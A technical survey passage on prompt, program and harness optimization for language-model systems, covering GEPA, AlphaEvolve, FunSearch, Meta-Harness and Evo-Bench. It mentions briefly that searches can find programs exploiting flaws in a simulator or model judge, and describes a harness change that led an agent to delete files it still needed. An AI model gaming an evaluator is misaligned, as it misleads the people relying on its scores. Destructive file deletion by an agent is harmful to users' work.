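The best-known claim about GEPA is that it needs "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO. The number comes from IFBench, where GRPO used 24,000 rollouts and GEPA used 678. IFBench was also where GEPA gained least, at 1.7 points over the starting program on a test of 294 examples. Chance alone typically shifts a score on a test of that size by nearly three points. About 600 of the 678 rollouts went on validation, which takes 300 per program, so the winner was apparently the first new program to be validated after the starting one. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where the gains were much larger, GEPA used a little over a quarter as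 many rollouts as GRPO.

The count is unfair to GEPA in another way, though, because it includes GEPA's validation rollouts, while GRPO's 24,000 are all training rollouts. GEPA learned from only 737 rollouts on HotpotQA and 558 on HoVer. It clearly did far better on those two tasks with far fewer rollouts, although the exact ratio of rollouts doesn't mean much.

### How good the GRPO runs were

A win over GRPO means less if the GRPO run was weak. On HotpotQA, GRPO raised the score by one point after 24,000 rollouts, and on IFBench it lowered the score by one. Better settings might well have produced larger gains. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for the step size, the penalty on drifting from the original model, and the limit on the size of each update. They acknowledge that careful tuning remains to be done.

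They also didn't train all the weights in the main comparison. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, beside it:

$$W' = W + c\,BA,$$

where *c* is a constant. The thin matrices had rank 16. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is common in reinforcement learning because it needs less computing, but it limits how the model can change.

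To check whether using LoRA mattered, Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, with two searches instead of three. GEPA's lead was about as large as before. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the HoVer result, but this test doesn't rule it out for the other tasks.

GEPA also received richer feedback than GRPO, an advantage separate from changing prompts instead of weights. On HotpotQA, GEPA's evaluator listed the relevant documents that the program had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that in such comparisons, a good result from few rollouts may reflect richer feedback rather than a better place to store what the system has learned. A fairer test would give GRPO the same feedback or give GEPA only the score.

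The number of rollouts also excludes reflection calls, in which a model reads traces and writes a new prompt. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA made only 64 of these calls on HotpotQA and between 17 and 90 on the other tasks. Even if each call cost as much as ten rollouts, the HotpotQA calls would add only about a tenth to GEPA's bill. With GPT-4.1 mini, all the GEPA runs together cost $86, compared with $76 for MIPROv2 at similar rollout budgets. Agrawal and colleagues give no price for GRPO, which ran on a high-end graphics processor while others generated the rollouts, so the saving in money is unknown.

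With more training, reinforcement learning would probably outperform GEPA on some tasks. Agrawal and colleagues expect weight updates to win where data is plentiful or large numbers of rollouts are practical. They note that earlier work using GRPO to update all the weights typically took 100,000 to 512,000 rollouts, at least four times as many as they used. But running their setup for longer might not help much, because on HotpotQA GRPO had already gone through its 150 training examples about 13 times. It would probably need more examples as well as more rollouts.

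### Later tests

Later results for GEPA vary widely. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-improved prompt gained only two points, which could have been chance. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, so correct answers were no longer marked wrong for their format. The average output also shrank by a third. The system did improve, but probably little of the gain came from better mathematics.

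If a prompt mainly fixes the format or adds a request for reasoning, a person may be able to write it without a search. *MAGE* (2026) reports a maths task on which a fixed step-by-step prompt scored 70.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt, and beat every reflection-based optimizer. In the same experiments, GEPA had only 30 training examples and sometimes settled on a narrow strategy that failed on new problems.

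*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. The evaluator gave 1 if the model's verdict matched the human one and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 mini wrote the new prompts, but after about 8,000 evaluations GEPA had found none better than the original. The validation set had 1,000 examples, so this allowed at most seven full tests of new prompts. The task may also be a bad fit for GEPA, because people's verdicts depend on the details of each case and it is hard to write an instruction that reproduces them.

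*p1* (2026) suggests a more general reason for such failures: prompt optimizers get little useful signal from tasks that have little in common. It offers this to explain why GEPA barely improved on the original model across sets of varied reasoning problems. Methods that used the whole training set worked well on IFBench, whose tasks are more alike. The explanation also fits the GEPA experiments, where the biggest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer. One good rule about what to search for next applies to nearly every question in those two benchmarks, and it's hard to imagine a similar rule for competition maths.

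Prompts from GEPA may also work poorly outside the setting that produced them. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts did very well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts beat them on both algebra and science questions. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on an agent that works in a computer terminal. After the first batch of tasks, the agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and appeared to include lessons from individual tasks, and performance on later tasks got worse.

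It is also unclear how much of GEPA's search procedure a good proposer needs. In *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), a stronger "teacher" model repeatedly revises a single prompt using feedback from rollouts, with no archive or Pareto frontier. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its lead grew with the strength of the teacher. That seems to conflict with the six-point benefit that Agrawal and colleagues found for Pareto selection, but the two results are compatible if an archive mainly protects a search against bad rewrites, which a strong teacher makes less often. GRPO still did better than Chang and Chen's method on some tasks.

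## Evolving programs against an automatic test

The same kind of loop can also produce an ordinary program, such as a rule for deciding which computer in a data centre should run the next job. A language model writes the candidates, but it usually has no role in the test, because the evaluator runs each program and scores the result. Unlike a prompt, the finished program works without a language model. The search also differs from one that improves an agent, because the model that wrote the program is no better than before.

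### FunSearch and its islands

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried this on the cap set problem. In this problem, each list of *n* numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2 is a point in space. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know the answer only up to *n* = 6.

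FunSearch needs an evaluation function, which here returns the size of the cap set. The researchers also wrote a skeleton program that builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities. This function initially gives every point the same priority.

FunSearch uses Codey, a frozen Google model for writing code, to propose new functions. Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, the worse labelled v0 and the better v1, followed by an empty function labelled v2 for the model to fill in. FunSearch discards the new function if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise it stores the function with its score.

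GEPA's Pareto rule stops one good candidate from taking over the search. FunSearch prevents the same problem by keeping several separate populations, called islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and the new function is added to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

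Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group *i*, with score *s*, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

A group that scores *T* points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next example. *T* shrinks as the island fills up, which makes selection stricter. It periodically returns to its starting value. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

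In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs found one that big. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved functions, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This improved FunSearch's bound on how fast cap sets grow with *n* from 2.2184 to 2.2202, compared with a previous best of 2.2180 before FunSearch.

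FunSearch also evolved a rule for bin packing, the task of fitting items into as few equal bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. A common rule, best fit, picks the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise tends to leave a larger space that later items can use. On the largest problems in a standard benchmark, FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit, although the search had used only much smaller problems.

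### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. The user marks the parts it may rewrite with comments in the code and provides an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Everything outside the marked blocks stays fixed. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

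1. Take a parent program from the database, plus some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. Have a Gemini model write its changes as diffs. Each diff quotes a passage of the current code exactly and gives the text to replace it.
4. Apply the diffs and run the new program through a cascade of tests that get harder. A program that does badly on the early tests never reaches the expensive ones.
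5. Store the program in the database with its scores.

The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, even if it scores well below the overall leader. Two frozen models write the diffs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of the ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, much as Promptbreeder does.

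Novikov and colleagues tested these parts one at a time. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they removed evolution, the background in the prompt, or the evolved instructions, and when they used only a small model.

Stronger models also make slower tests practical, because the search needs fewer samples. FunSearch needed about a million samples, so each test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can use around 100 compute-hours to test each one. At those limits, each search would use hundreds of thousands of hours of testing, though on different hardware.

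### Matrix multiplication and data-centre scheduling

The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of blocks and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

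The saving grows with matrix size because the method can be applied recursively, with each entry treated as a smaller matrix. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of recursion need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90. In practice, complex arithmetic and extra additions can easily cancel out that saving.

| Sizes multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
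|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve beat the record for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. Each candidate was an optimization program that used gradients to search for multiplication methods, rather than a method itself. The evaluator ran each program from different random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number. The gradients adjusted only the numbers that define a multiplication method, while Gemini's weights stayed frozen.

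Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The scheduling result has more practical value. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have processor capacity that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that can take a job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

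$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

If the job needs half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, that machine scores −3. If the job needs 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, the machine scores −5.25. Borg therefore chooses the first machine, where the job won't leave most of the processor capacity free with little memory to go with it.

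The evaluator was a simulator running on past workloads, and Google's engineers checked the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. Once in service, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers chose it over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug.

### Records in 2026

The Ramsey number *R*(*r*, *s*) is the smallest group size that guarantees either *r* people who all know each other or *s* people who are all strangers to each other. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds on nine of these numbers. Earlier bounds mostly came from specialised search programs that each produced a few results, whereas AlphaEvolve wrote the search programs for all nine.

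Some of these records were easier to break than they looked. Nagda and colleagues raised the lower bound on *R*(4, 20) from 234 to 237 in March, and by August *Ramsey number $R(4, 20) \ge 252$* (2026) had raised it by another 15. In October, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) improved two other bounds with search code that an AI coding agent wrote and ran under the author's guidance.

The gains were larger in quantum computing. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits for eight tasks. On seven of them, the new circuits needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, than the best known designs. On the eighth, the search found a new design that made a previously impractical algorithm usable.

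The search can also be much simpler than AlphaEvolve's. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, for a total of $28. A single Python script kept one best program and called a language model once per step, with no islands or program database. This is consistent with the finding that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, because in that test the model always started again from the original program, while the circle-packing script built on its latest success.

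*AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts more work into each candidate program by having an agent run its own experiments between formal evaluations instead of writing the program in a single reply. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### From a better program to cheaper training

One of AlphaEvolve's programs now helps to train Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's candidate programs. Training a large model involves a huge number of matrix multiplications. A low-level program called a kernel divides each one into smaller pieces, or tiles, that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the hardware, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

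Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite that rule. They collected matrix shapes from real uses of the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for checking. The evaluator timed the kernel on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The choice of tiles affects how fast the multiplication runs but not what it computes, so the search couldn't gain speed by changing the computation's result.

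The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule. Google put the new rule into production, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of several months of engineering work, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering work at weeks.

The two percentages show roughly how much of the training time this kernel used. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, and *f* is the kernel's share of training time, then

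$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.01,$$

which gives an *f* of about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains that the default model for writing candidates changes as newer Gemini models come out. Code found by a frozen model can therefore help later searches, because it shortens the training that can produce a better model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say that this feedback takes months. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

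No weights changed during the search. The tiling rule saves time on the chips but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations the training method requires, so a limit based on training operations would not reflect the saving.

AlphaEvolve may also make training cheaper through better chips. Its first TPU change removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Google's other design tools independently caught the same problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the next generation of TPUs includes a circuit the system designed, and that engineers now use it regularly in TPU design. The review gives no figure for the effect on training.

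Outside Google, some reported gains are far larger. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. The search tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Klarna's engineers mention deep changes to the architecture, so the search changed the model itself as well as its training speed. Experts had probably also tuned Google's training code more beforehand, which would leave less to gain.

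### Problems without a cheap, reliable test

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a part of the program that it can evolve separately. Theorem proving, for example, was outside its scope because they found it unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score.

Proof checkers have since made some of this work possible. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs and checks them by computer, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in *Science and Technology Daily*.

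A proof can also replace a test that nobody can run. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, so an evaluator can't score a large one by running it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) reports a system in which teams of AI agents write such programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean verifies both that a program is correct and how many resources it needs to run. Correctness is pass or fail, so resource use supplies the graded score. The programs improved on earlier ones by a factor of 290 for quantum arithmetic and 11 for a simulation relevant to fusion.

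Many scientific questions need a physical experiment, and Novikov and colleagues treat tasks that require manual experiments as out of scope for AlphaEvolve. A simulator can sometimes replace the experiment. AlphaEvolve used one for data-centre scheduling, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model as a judge, but its developers have not optimized it for that. The simulator or the judge can be wrong, and a search may then find programs that exploit the error.

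Someone still has to decide what an automatic test should measure. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts. It scored programs on their accuracy over the first 7 days and over 28 days, with a heavy penalty for forecasting too little demand, and a different penalty could have favoured a different program.

Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The definition of a mathematical problem often determines how to score solutions, whereas researchers in other sciences may discover what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

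## Searching over agent designs and harness code

The scheduling formula and tiling rule that AlphaEvolve found run without a language model. But the search can also cover an agent's whole harness, so that each candidate is a complete agent design. Testing a candidate then takes more compute, because a model works through a whole task in every rollout.

### Early searches over agent designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named this research area ADAS and proposed Meta Agent Search. In this method, a language model called the meta-agent writes each new agent as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The meta-agent works within a framework of under 100 lines that supplies basics such as calling a model.

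1. Put some well-known hand-made designs in the archive, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. Show the meta-agent the archive. Have it describe a new design, write the code, and check twice that the design is really new.
3. Run the new agent on validation tasks. If it crashes, give the meta-agent up to five attempts to fix it.
4. Add the agent and its score to the archive, and repeat.

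The meta-agent stays the same throughout. In the experiments it was GPT-4, and the agents it designed ran on GPT-3.5. The table gives test scores after 30 rounds, with OPRO's optimized prompts for comparison.

| Test | Best hand-made design | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Maths in several languages | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
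| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, which a better design can't fix.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the candidates in a tree instead of a list. It searches over workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls and can include ready-made steps such as "review and revise" or "answer several times and vote". In each round, AFlow picks one of the best workflows so far, or occasionally the blank starting one, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet make a single change. It then runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and records whether the change improved on the parent workflow. When AFlow picks that parent again, it shows Claude which changes have already failed.

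On GSM8K, the first successful rounds each added a ready-made step, and later successful rounds reworded a prompt. Round 5 added a reviewer that changed answers without doing any new reasoning, and accuracy fell.

After 20 rounds of search, with GPT-4o-mini doing the tasks, AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks. The best hand-made method averaged 76.0, and asking the model directly averaged 72.8. AFlow's developers also ran Meta Agent Search, which averaged 67.2. A rerun by competitors is weak evidence against a method, but this one shows that such a search can produce an agent that does worse than the model alone.

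### Giving the proposer the full record

Meta-Harness (Lee and colleagues, March 2026) gives the proposer a folder for every harness tested so far, containing its code, scores and traces, and sets almost no search rules. In each round the proposer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, looks through these folders and writes one or more new harnesses. A quick test removes any that don't run. A separate program scores the rest and adds their folders to the collection. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

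Lee and colleagues argue that harnesses need this much history because a decision about what to store or look up may only matter many steps later. A score can't show that link, and a summary may leave out the detail needed to find it. In one run where they logged what the proposer read, it opened a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between old code and traces.

They also tested the proposer with less information, on a text-classification task. The table gives the accuracy of the harnesses it wrote, measured on the examples used in the search.

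| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Everything, including traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Even the median harness found with the traces beat the best one from either restricted version. The summaries didn't help. Including the traces had a much larger effect than most changes to a search procedure, though Lee and colleagues measured it on only one of their three tasks.

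On the same task, two older optimizers did worse than writing the same number of harnesses independently, with no optimization loop. The best independently written harness scored 44.2%, compared with 40.2% for GEPA's best and 43.3% for the best from OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve.

### What Meta-Harness found

In the text-classification experiment, the model GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selected which information to store and what to show the model later. The three datasets involved predicting criminal charges from case descriptions (215 possible labels), diseases from symptoms (22), and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule (180). The chosen harness averaged 48.6% on test examples. The best hand-designed harness, ACE, averaged 40.9% and used 50,800 tokens of context, compared with 11,400 for the chosen harness.

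The winning harness builds one prompt in three parts. It first lists every possible label. Then, for each label, it gives the stored example most similar to the new case. Finally, it adds pairs of examples that closely resemble each other but have different labels. For a new theft case, the prompt might include an old theft and an old robbery with nearly the same facts, which draws attention to the detail that separates the two charges.

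Most of the 7.7-point gain came from the legal dataset, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemistry dataset, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE. When Lee and colleagues tested the new harness on nine datasets the search had never used, its lead over ACE shrank to 2.9 points.

The second experiment gave models a library of more than 500,000 solved maths problems, and the harness chose which solutions to put in the prompt. After 109 candidates, the search selected a harness that sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and uses a different lookup method for each. For combinatorics, it fetches 20 similar problems, removes near-duplicates and keeps three, favouring hard ones. For geometry, it takes the two closest matches and one hard reference problem.

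On 200 olympiad-level problems, this harness raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1% to 38.8%. Looking up examples with ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the lookup itself, and the discovered rules added 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. Without that model, which gained 3.0 points, the average gain is slightly higher, at about 5.1 points.

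The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The search started from two strong open harnesses, one of them Terminus-KIRA. The first two candidates each combined bug fixes with new instructions about cleaning up afterwards, and scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. The proposer identified the cleanup instructions as the change both candidates shared. These instructions had led the agent to delete files it still needed. When the proposer tried the bug fixes alone, the score fell by only 1.1 points.

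Three more changes to the agent's control code and prompts also failed. On the seventh attempt, the proposer left the existing code alone and added an environment snapshot, which produced the best candidate so far. Before the first model call, the harness runs a shell command that collects the file list, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It puts the results in the first prompt. The change takes about 80 lines of code and saves the two to four turns that agents usually spend gathering this information.

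With Opus 4.6, the final harness solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2, ahead of Terminus-KIRA at 74.7% but behind the best hand-made agent on the public leaderboard at 81.8%. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next best. Each lead is about two tasks. This result is the weakest of the three because the leads are small and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks, since they thought the benchmark too small to divide. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that this breaks the usual separation of training and test data.

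### Repairing harnesses for office work

*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) kept the test tasks separate and searched for harnesses for three kinds of business task: tracing the cause of a computer outage, handling IT support requests in a database, and doing finance work across 47 simulated applications. GPT-5.4 was both the agent's model and the proposer.

One method first runs the default harness on every task and records how it fails. The tasks are then divided so that each type of failure appears in both the search tasks and the selection tasks, and the remaining tasks are held out until the end. The proposer reads traces from the search tasks and suggests changes to the harness. Results on the selection tasks, whose contents the proposer never sees, determine whether a change is kept. To save money, the loop runs the selection tasks only after a change has turned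 one failed task, chosen by the proposer, into a success.

| Benchmark | Default harness | New harness | Gain on held-out tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer outages (40 tasks) | 40.0% | 75.0% | 31.7 points | $3.26 → $2.70 |
| IT support (103 tasks) | 23.3% | 43.7% | 15.1 points | $1.23 → $0.58 |
| Finance (100 tasks) | 57.1% | 83.2% | 29.3 points | $0.14 → $0.10 |

The scores in the second and third columns cover all tasks, but the held-out gains are nearly as large, and in finance larger.

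The loop accepted only 21 changes across the three benchmarks, and many were simple fixes. The IT support server rejected requests that contained certain empty fields, so the new harness removes those fields before sending a request. In finance, the loop added a calculator and an instruction to work out relative dates from the simulation's clock.

Such repairs help more when the starting harness is worse. Codex, a hand-built agent that already tidied up its requests in a similar way, scored 41.7% on the IT support tasks without any search, close to the new harness's 43.7%.

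Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes much the same problem in legal work. Harvey, a legal AI company, publishes a benchmark in which an agent reads a folder of contracts and emails and writes a document such as a memo. A second model grades the document against a long list of criteria, but it only reads files with exactly the right name in the right folder. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes wrote a sound analysis but scored zero because it saved the file in the wrong place.

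Hugging Face used the Meta-Harness loop with a stricter rule for keeping changes. Claude Opus 4.8 copied the current best harness and added one new mechanism, and the loop ran the result three times on each of 24 tasks. Its score was

$$\text{score} = c + 0.5\,a - 0.005\,t,$$

where *c* is the share of criteria met, *a* is the share of tasks with every criterion met, and *t* is the number of tokens per task in millions. A new harness had to win by at least 0.01, just above the variation left after averaging three runs. The last term means that a harness using two million extra tokens per task has to meet an extra 1% of the criteria to break even.

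On 100 held-out tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, and the number of tasks with every criterion met rose from zero to five. The largest single gain in the search, from 72.8% to 79.2% on the 24 tasks, came from code that puts finished documents where the judge will find them. The model wrote long documents in several pieces, each overwriting the last. In another candidate, the harness recovered the lost pieces from the trace and joined them, raising the score of one compliance manual from 47% to 92% with no further model calls.

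The search stalled at around 83% on its 24 tasks. Many of the remaining errors were substantive, such as wrong calculations and citations in a tax analysis. Better prompts might fix some of these, but fixing the rest probably requires a better model.

### Which models can improve a harness

All these searches used a leading model as the proposer. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that matters by having nine models each improve the same basic harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting harness could do little except run shell commands. Each model could test up to 20 versions on 160 visible tasks, and its final version then ran on 448 held-out tasks in web research, office work and general agent work.

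| Who wrote the harness | Research | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

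All nine models improved the harness, by 6.2 to 16.6 points overall. The best came close to the human result, which combines three specialised harnesses, one for each type of work. But about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from web research, where the starting harness had no search tool and adding one was an obvious first step. No model gained more than 3.3 points on office work.

Huang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably also makes the gains look larger. They favoured tasks on which better harnesses got better results, which they judged using 12 harnesses written by four models. Three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, then took the top three places. Each model had only one run, and scores for identical versions of a harness differed by up to 2.2 points within a run, so the results don't show which of the top two models is better.

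Still, the run records show differences in how the models worked. GPT-5.6 Sol built a web search tool and a program that strips clutter from web pages. It also wrote separate instructions for each type of task and a guard that stops the agent from sending an email it was only supposed to draft. Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a similar way and undid changes when the evidence went against them. Qwen3.7-Max and MiniMax M3 mostly added web tools, specialised prompts and safety filters.

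Two of the weaker proposers failed to build on their best versions. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the visible tasks with its tenth version, then added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. The repaired version scored 45.4. Qwen attributed most of the difference to chance and submitted the repaired version instead of the tenth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on its third version. After that it mostly adjusted prompts and filters. It opened raw traces only four times in the whole run and used its last two tests on code it hadn't changed.

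Kimi K2.7 Code avoided these mistakes. It opened traces 52 times, undid harmful changes and submitted its best version, yet it finished level with the other two on the held-out tasks. After reaching its best version, it tried seven small adjustments, none of which produced an improvement. Good record-keeping stops a search from going backwards, but further progress still depends on the proposer's ability to propose useful changes.

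*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) gives similar advice based on work with small models. It finds that diagnosing failures is the main bottleneck, and that more tests or more rounds help only if the proposer can come up with good candidates. It also finds that harnesses for weaker models are harder to build. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful changes to a harness from the ability to benefit from them. Evo-Bench's main ranking measures only the first ability, because every proposer wrote changes for the same model.

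### Moving a harness to another model

A developer can put a different model inside a finished harness, and the gains often carry over. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the harnesses they had developed with GPT-5.4 and ran them unchanged with other GPT and Qwen models. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 11 to 46 points. On the outage tasks, GPT-5.4-mini went from 33.1% to 79.4%, well above the 50.8% that the stronger GPT-5.5 scored in the default harness. (These scores include tasks from the search, so they are better evidence of transfer to new models than to new tasks.)

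The best harness for one model may not be the best for another, though. Hu and colleagues moved three agents designed for GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet and tested them on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The agent that had scored highest with GPT-3.5 reached 38.7%, slightly below a hand-made design, while the one that had come third reached 48.3%. In AFlow's tests on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with a workflow developed for it, 90.8% with one developed for DeepSeek-V2.5, and 87.0% with no workflow.

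The legal experiment suggests that a harness's code can transfer to a different model family better than its prompts. Hugging Face took a harness from partway through the search and ran it on two other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a close relative of the original model, gained 14.4 points. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different family, gained only 0.4 because two effects nearly canceled out. Code that repaired badly formed tool calls stopped Nemotron from crashing, but prompts written for DeepSeek's behavior made it worse at tasks it could already do.

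One harness may not suit every task. Qwen3.7-Max's harness for GLM-5.2 raised the overall Evo-Bench score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that adjusts the harness for each task. This changes the small model's weights, but the model doing the task stays frozen.

### What a search costs and what it saves

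A search can cost from a few dollars to thousands. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search. In Evo-Bench, the proposer alone cost less than $1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the tests, which can take up to 4,480 rollouts per run. *HarnessX* (2026) gives its proposer 100–175 million tokens per benchmark.

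Testing candidates can easily cost more than writing them. In the legal study, each evaluation cost roughly $120 to $160 for the agent's work and the judge's marking. The 22 evaluations cost about $3,000 in total, on top of a subscription for the proposer.

A search pays for itself once the savings on each task add up to its price. If the search costs *C*, and the new harness lowers the cost of a task from *k*₀ to *k*₁, the break-even number of tasks is

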